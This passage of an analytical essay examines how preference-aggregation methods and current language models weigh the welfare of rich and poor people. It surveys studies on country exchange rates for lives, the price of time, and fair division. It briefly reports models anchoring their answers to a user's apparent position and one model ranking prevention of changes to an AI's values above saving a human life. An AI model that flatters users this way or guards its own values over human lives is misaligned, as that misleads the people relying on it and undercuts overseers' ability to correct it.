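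Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which keeps the pooled data but changes how developers fit the reward. Developers choose scores that rank the preferred response first in as many comparisons as possible, rather than scores that match the choice rates. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that wins more than half the time also has the higher average utility. The method therefore recovers the right order, provided a unit of choice noise is worth the same to everyone.

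The test used 200 simulated Americans, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which they disagreed fell from about 12% to 8%. These preferences weren't perfectly symmetric, so the method can work when its symmetry assumption doesn't hold exactly. But it fails in the example where one person feels strongly and three feel mildly the other way, because the sign estimator picks y, which 53% chose. The same pattern arises when a project means a great deal to a few poor people and slightly inconveniences many others.

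In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) removed choice noise from the comparison. They asked 26 people from academic communities to choose between overall results of the American heart transplant system. The results covered six measures, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm needed about 40 questions per person to estimate how much weight they put on each measure. The researchers then scaled each person's vector of weights to the same length, which gave everyone the same total strength, and averaged the vectors.

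On average, respondents put 37% of the weight on life years gained and 9% on transplants for patients from poor communities. The researchers trained an allocation policy on the averaged weights and tested it in a simulation using patient records from 2019. The learned policy scored 95% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the existing policy. It also raised the transplant rate among patients from poor communities from 58.8% to 66.2%.

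Scaling assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, much like the zero-one rule that Hausman discussed. It keeps careful respondents from outweighing careless ones, but it also keeps people with more at stake from counting for more. The result also depends on the scaling method. Suppose one respondent cares only about survival and another cares equally about all six measures. If we scale the lists to equal length, as the study did, survival gets 41% of the combined weight. If we make each person's weights add up to one, it gets 58%. Because the respondents were not chosen as patients, the average compares opinions about the system. Patients are compared within the measures, where a year of life counts the same whoever gains it.

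Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's utility from that person's own choices, add the utilities up and look for the system that produces the highest total. They cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to support using a weighted sum, though the theorem doesn't specify the weights. They also limit how far anyone's welfare may fall below what it would be if the system chose at random. Mathematically, this limit works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

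They applied this framework to choices about kidney allocation, trolley problems, language model responses and the distribution of donated food. In the food data, 19 people with a stake in a food rescue programme each made 45 choices between possible recipients, described by features such as poverty, income and distance. Following a randomly chosen person's preferences would lose 31% of the achievable total welfare in the food data, compared with 16% for kidneys, 26% for language model responses and 42% for trolley problems. The loss was smaller in data sets where the majority on each question was larger on average.

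Among 2,387 people who had rated language model responses, both the system that maximised total welfare and pooled RLHF left some worse off than random choices would have. The limits prevented this. Tighter limits reduced average welfare more, and most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

The table applies each method to the four raters in the example.

| Method | What it assumes about people | Reply it gives |
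|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | Every label counts the same | y |
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | Groups' reward levels are comparable | x 21% of the time, if each group's worse reply scores zero |
| Sign estimator | A unit of choice noise is worth the same to all, and preferences are symmetric | y |
| Scaled utilities | Everyone's preferences are equally strong overall | y |
| Highest total | A unit of choice noise is worth the same to all | x |
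| Highest total, nobody worse off than under random choice | The same, with random choice as a common zero | Each reply half the time |

The strictest limit on harm leads to a coin toss because any lean towards x makes people like R slightly worse off than chance would, and any lean towards y does the same to P. Over many questions, a system could offset a loss on one with a gain on another. But the limit still protects R's position as firmly as P's, because it measures harm against random choice rather than against how well each person's life is going. None of these methods uses P's $1,000 a year as an input, so it affects the outcome only if poverty makes P choose more consistently or a designer adds it as a separate weight.

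Using the strength of people's preferences also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Under the highest-total rule, anyone who, like R, always chose y would appear to care about it enormously. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that rules based only on which side each person takes avoid this, and pooled RLHF approaches such a rule as raters become perfectly consistent. So a designer has to choose between a method that ignores how much P needs the money and one that a well-informed R could manipulate.

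### How people think preferences should be combined

Developers could also ask people directly which rule to use. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, showed American participants three proposals from a health department and asked which was the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one case, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

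| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian who treats dollars as welfare picks the second proposal, which has the largest sum. The third has the largest product. Other cases involved waiting times, travel times or years of life.

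When the product and sum rules led to different proposals, between 54% and 76% of answers followed the product and between 11% and 18% followed the sum, depending on which charts participants saw. The product also did better than a rule that maximises the smallest benefit. Support for the product was lowest without charts, but so was understanding. When both rules led to the same proposal, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

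These answers don't show that people reject utilitarianism. A utilitarian who thinks a second $50 helps less than the first could also choose the third proposal. The question asked for a compromise, which may have led people to look for something every group could accept. And the participants knew nothing about how well off the groups were to begin with.

That last omission is serious for P. If we score a gain of zero as 1, the lowest value in the study, the product of the gains is 400 for option A, 10,000 for B and 80,000 for C. Multiplying everyone's final consumption also puts C first, since it ranks the options the same way as the utilitarian sum at η = 1. A designer who took the product rule from this survey would fund the rich person's project, which is probably not what the participants intended.

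Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) also tested how people choose a principle when they don't know whom it will favour. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* reports five studies with about 2,500 participants. Each participant belonged to a group in which some members were better placed than others, and chose how an AI assistant should help the group. Participants who didn't know their own position were more likely than those who did to want the assistant to put the worst-off member first. Attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference. Those who didn't know their position more often gave fairness as their reason, and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position.

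This is closer to Rawls's prediction than to Harsanyi's, although preferring to help the worst-off member of a small group isn't the same as accepting maximin however much others lose. It also suggests that developers could use raters differently, by telling them they are equally likely to be P, M or R and asking which reply they would want. P would then have some protection without rating anything, as long as the raters understood what living on $1,000 a year is like. Some raters would still reason like Harsanyi and others like Rawls, so the developers would have to decide how to combine their answers.

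## What weights current language models apply

Training on pooled feedback can favour some people over others without anybody having chosen the weights. Researchers try to infer these weights from the choices trained models make. They have had models compare lives in different countries, put a price on an hour's wait, and divide goods, tasks and losses. None of these studies tested which project a model would fund when told what P, M and R live on, so the results show how models lean in related choices, not which η they would apply. The newest models studied include GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones.

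### Lives in different countries

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. One outcome might be that 500 people from Nigeria survive a terminal illness, and the other that 600 people from Japan do. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ that best fitted the answers, assuming that

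probability of choosing x over y = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)]/√(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Utility here summarises a model's choices and doesn't measure anyone's welfare. The larger models chose consistently. They preferred x to y, y to z and z to x less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates between lives in different countries by fitting a utility curve for each country, *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. They used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) interprets the same results as giving Nigerian lives about 20 times the weight of American ones, with lives in Pakistan, India,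 Brazil, China, Japan and Europe in between, in descending order.

That order runs roughly from poor countries to rich ones, so it looks like priority for the worse off. As a priority weight, the ratio would be very steep. It is well above the 7.6 to 1 by which the logarithmic formula favoured P over R with zero welfare at $500, although average incomes in Nigeria and the United States are much closer together than those of P and R. It would also favour the wrong people, such as a rich Nigerian over a homeless American.

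The exchange rates depend heavily on the fitted curve. If *b* is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States and *a* is 1 in both countries, one Japanese life trades for 3.2 American lives. If *a* is instead 0.5 in both, one Japanese life trades for ten. A lower *a* means that the model's choices depend less on how many people survive, so even a modest preference for one country can produce a large exchange rate.

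The question is also ambiguous because it asks which "state of the world" the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option will die. A model could be picking the more welcome news rather than deciding whom to save.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking came from forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o rate its preference between people from 11 countries on a scale with no midpoint, and a ranking of countries appeared. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison. They averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so they didn't directly test the claim that GPT-4o weighted one life as much as ten others, but their result makes that claim hard to defend.

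Forced choices still matter. A clinic with one dose left must choose who gets it, even if it has no preference, and a system that always breaks ties in favour of the same country will treat people unequally. A designer could prevent this by telling the system to break ties at random.

Arctotherium reran the experiment on newer models in October 2025 and found no common pattern across countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the highest-ranked nationality only 33% more than the lowest, and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Americans first. GPT-5 valued nationalities almost equally, but it was tested only on questions about deaths because Arctotherium ran out of money before trying the version about terminal illness.

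The weights depend on how the questions are worded. When the questions were about terminal illness, answers from most of the models gave white people's lives far less weight than those of other racial groups. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was about half as large when the questions were about years of healthy life, and people from the Middle East ranked below white people when the questions were about deaths. Arctotherium warns that many answers about deaths were unusable. All the models answered without reasoning first.

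### Do the rankings carry over?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that newer models answer such questions consistently. For seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, utilities fitted to some choices between countries predicted about 93% of the rest. They then tested whether the rankings affected the quality of the models' work. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%.

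So a model that ranks Nigerian lives above American ones doesn't seem to work harder to save Nigerians. This somewhat eases the worry that the rankings are hidden goals, but it is less relevant to allocation, where the model's answer is itself the decision. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice did follow the models' stated preferences. Giving donation advice is much more like choosing between P and R than writing a good or bad essay is.

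The exchange rates also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, compare 50 outcomes. The models faced the same choices when asked directly and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and they could reason before answering. They ranked the outcomes similarly in each setting, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, and preferred saving a life to receiving money and receiving money to owing it. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times the lowest.

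A shift of that size is enough to change the choice in the worked case, where C leads A by only 1.75 to 1 at η = 1. A model that counted P's and R's welfare equally in one setting would choose C, but if its rate shifted towards P by a factor of 2.47 in another setting, it would choose A.

For a tenth of the pairs, the rate changed by a factor of about 22 or more. Some of these extreme values are probably artefacts, because Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero, and dividing by a utility close to zero gives an enormous ratio. The median is less affected. Some reversals are also clear without ratios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none when it was asked the bare question.

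Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under translation, rephrasing and new labels for the options. Those checks show that a model answers one kind of question consistently, but not that it will use the same rates when an aid agency asks it to write a funding memo.

### The price of an hour's wait

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to accept or refuse payments of $1 to $25 on behalf of users whose appointments had been delayed by an hour. The users differed only by country, and the study covered 193 countries using three wordings of the question. It estimated the payment at which each model switched from refusing to accepting.

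| Model | Europe | Africa | Variation between countries explained by mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.70 | $13.10 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.60 | $2.30 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.30 | $1.10 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $8.80 | $4.60 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $18.50 | $16.50 | 24% |
| Average | $12.20 | $7.50 | |

Every model set the highest price in Europe, and four of the five set the lowest in Africa. When income explained less of a model's answers, those answers tended to depend more on how the question was worded, though income figures were available for only 113 countries. With one wording of the question, Mistral Large 3 set the price at $25 in every country in the world.

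DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are probably basing their values on local wages. Economists often value time by what a person could have earned in it, and a model could have learned this from their writing. This approach also makes sense when acting for a single user. Suppose P and R each work 2,000 hours a year and earn what they consume. At market exchange rates, P earns about 20 cents an hour and R earns $50. An assistant would serve R badly by accepting $5 for an hour of R's time. But if it applied Claude Haiku 4.5's African average to P, it would turn down $10 for an hour of P's time, which is more than nine days of P's consumption. A high price isn't necessarily generous, because the user gets nothing if the offer is lower.

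The experiment can't show how closely models would tie price to earnings at these extremes. The lowest offer was five times P's hourly earnings and the highest was half of R's, so a 250-fold difference in earnings could produce at most a 25-fold difference in price.

If a company uses the same numbers to decide who should wait, they become a welfare weighting. With GLM-5.2's averages, delaying five African users by an hour costs $5.50 and delaying one European costs $6.30, so a system that minimised total cost would delay the five Africans. This is the willingness-to-pay test that favoured option C. Welfare weights can correct this. If the price of an hour rises in proportion to income and η is 1, P's hour costs a hundredth as much as R's in PPP dollars, but each of those dollars is worth a hundred times as much to P, so an hour's wait counts equally for both.

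He and colleagues take no position on which behaviour is fair. Their results support using the prices to advise one person about an offer, provided the model has more information about that person than their nationality, but don't support using unweighted prices to choose between people.

The prices favour people in rich countries, whereas GPT-4o's exchange rates favoured people in poor ones. The two results are compatible, since someone can believe that an hour of work earns less in Nigeria and that a Nigerian life matters at least as much as any other. They also come from different models. But they show that the weight a model gives to the poor isn't a single quantity. If a hospital used one model both to schedule appointments and to ration a drug, the model could favour people in rich countries in the first task and people in poor ones in the second.

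### Dividing goods, tasks and losses

Shi and colleagues scored 20 models on how evenly and productively they shared out tasks. Random allocation scored 27.63, and only five models did better. GPT-5-High came last with 17.97. Every model distributed the tasks less evenly than random allocation did, with evenness of at most 0.64 compared with 0.82. This unevenness brought fairly little output, at most 69 per unit of cost, while a simple rule that favoured the strongest recent performers reached 122. These results don't fit a strong preference for output any better than a preference for equality. Threats and temptations in the prompt also made the allocations more even, which suggests that the models' balance between equality and output wasn't settled.

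A model's division of goods may also reflect its method more than its values. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four 2024 models on problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had earlier given to people. One problem is to divide three goods and 5 units of money among three people, who value the goods as follows:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
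|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets good 1, the second good 2 and the third good 3, their totals are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the second person the money then brings everyone to 45. About 55% of people proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

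When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of ready-made divisions, GPT-4o picked the most equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 70% of the time in all but one. The models' explanations show why the results differed when they had to produce a division themselves. They tended to give each good, one at a time, to someone who valued it highly, and often made errors in comparing values. This procedure rarely produces an equal division. The other two models almost never picked the equal division even from a menu, so they may really tolerate inequality.

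The second test is closer to the worked case because the system is given projects A, B and C to choose from. If it designed its own projects, the first test would be closer.

Newer models don't agree much better with people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) cast each model as one of four people sharing ten items, asked whether its own share was acceptable or whether it would swap, and compared each answer with that of a human participant who had seen the same problem. Agreement ranged from 55% to 67%. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, reached 61%, less than the much smaller Phi-4. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did, and they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else at their own expense. When asked whether a share was acceptable, three models tended to compare it with an equal portion or with other people's shares, but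 when asked about swapping, they tended to look for the best deal. The models answered as recipients rather than allocators, so this is only indirect evidence about how they would treat P.

Even a precise estimate of how much a model dislikes inequality can leave its behaviour in doubt if the estimate is close to a threshold. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tests Gemma, a Google model, in a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. It estimates a "guilt" parameter β of about 0.54, which is the utility the model loses for each unit by which it is ahead. In a two-person split, giving away one more unit lowers the model's payoff by one unit and narrows its lead by two, so doing so raises its utility whenever β is above 0.5. An equal split is therefore the best choice at 0.54, but if β were 0.49, the model would do best to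 keep as much as the other player will accept.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide a real social budget among 12 spending areas in Spain and Germany. The same bias appeared in both countries, and the paper suggests that it reflects what public debate focuses on more than what European welfare states spend. If so, P's problems would get money according to how often people write about them.

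### Where the questioning starts

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried to measure aversion to inequality directly. They assumed that a model ranks outcomes by the losses *s* that different groups suffer, combined as

(Σ *w* × *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *w* is a group's weight. At *p* = 1 this is a weighted average of the losses, as a utilitarian would want if the losses are in units of welfare. As *p* rises, larger losses count for more, and at infinity only the largest matters.

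Each question narrows the possible range of *p*. Suppose a model must choose whether two equally weighted groups lose 10 and 0 or 6 and 6. The first option has a lower average loss (5 against 6) but a larger maximum loss. The two options tie when *p* is about 1.36, so a model that picks the second must have a higher *p*. The next question tests a value within the remaining range. On average, the method needed no more than ten questions to reach an answer.

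Becquey and colleagues ran the search 100 times from each end of the range on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4, using a story about disaster relief. When the search began at *p* = 1, all four models appeared approximately utilitarian. When it began at infinity, they tended to appear more egalitarian. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the early questions anchor the models, which may adjust their answers to match the user's apparent position. The search also cannot recover from a misleading early answer, because it permanently discards half of the range.

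An analyst who had started from only one end would have reported a precise but misleading value. This result and those of Trhlik and colleagues are strong evidence against the claim that models hold stable weights, if a weight is a number that a designer could look up and rely on. Models do have stable coarse rankings, such as lives above money, but the choice between A and C depends on finer differences, which change with the task, the wording and the order of the questions.

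Even a stable *p* wouldn't be a priority weight in the earlier sense, because the formula depends on how much each group loses and not on how well off it was before. With equal group weights, a loss of 10 to P counts the same as a loss of 10 to R.

### What developers publish

Developers' documents state principles rather than numerical weights. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists fairness, equality and the safety of vulnerable groups among many values for the model to weigh. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider how severe a harm would be and how many people it would affect, and care about people other than those instructing it. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should apply consistent standards to people and leave demographic details aside unless the context calls for them.

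Both documents plainly count against trading ten American lives for one Japanese life. Neither settles whether $400 for P should come before $80,000 for R, because severity favours P but neither specifies how much larger a gain to R must be to outweigh it. The rule about demographic details doesn't settle the price of an hour's wait either, because a user's country is arguably relevant to their earnings.

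Both companies also have their models follow, within limits, the instructions of the businesses that deploy them. An aid agency can tell the model to serve the poorest first, or give it a value of η and a formula. If the agency says only that the money should promote wellbeing, the model has to supply the weights, and the agency can't learn them in advance by asking the model.
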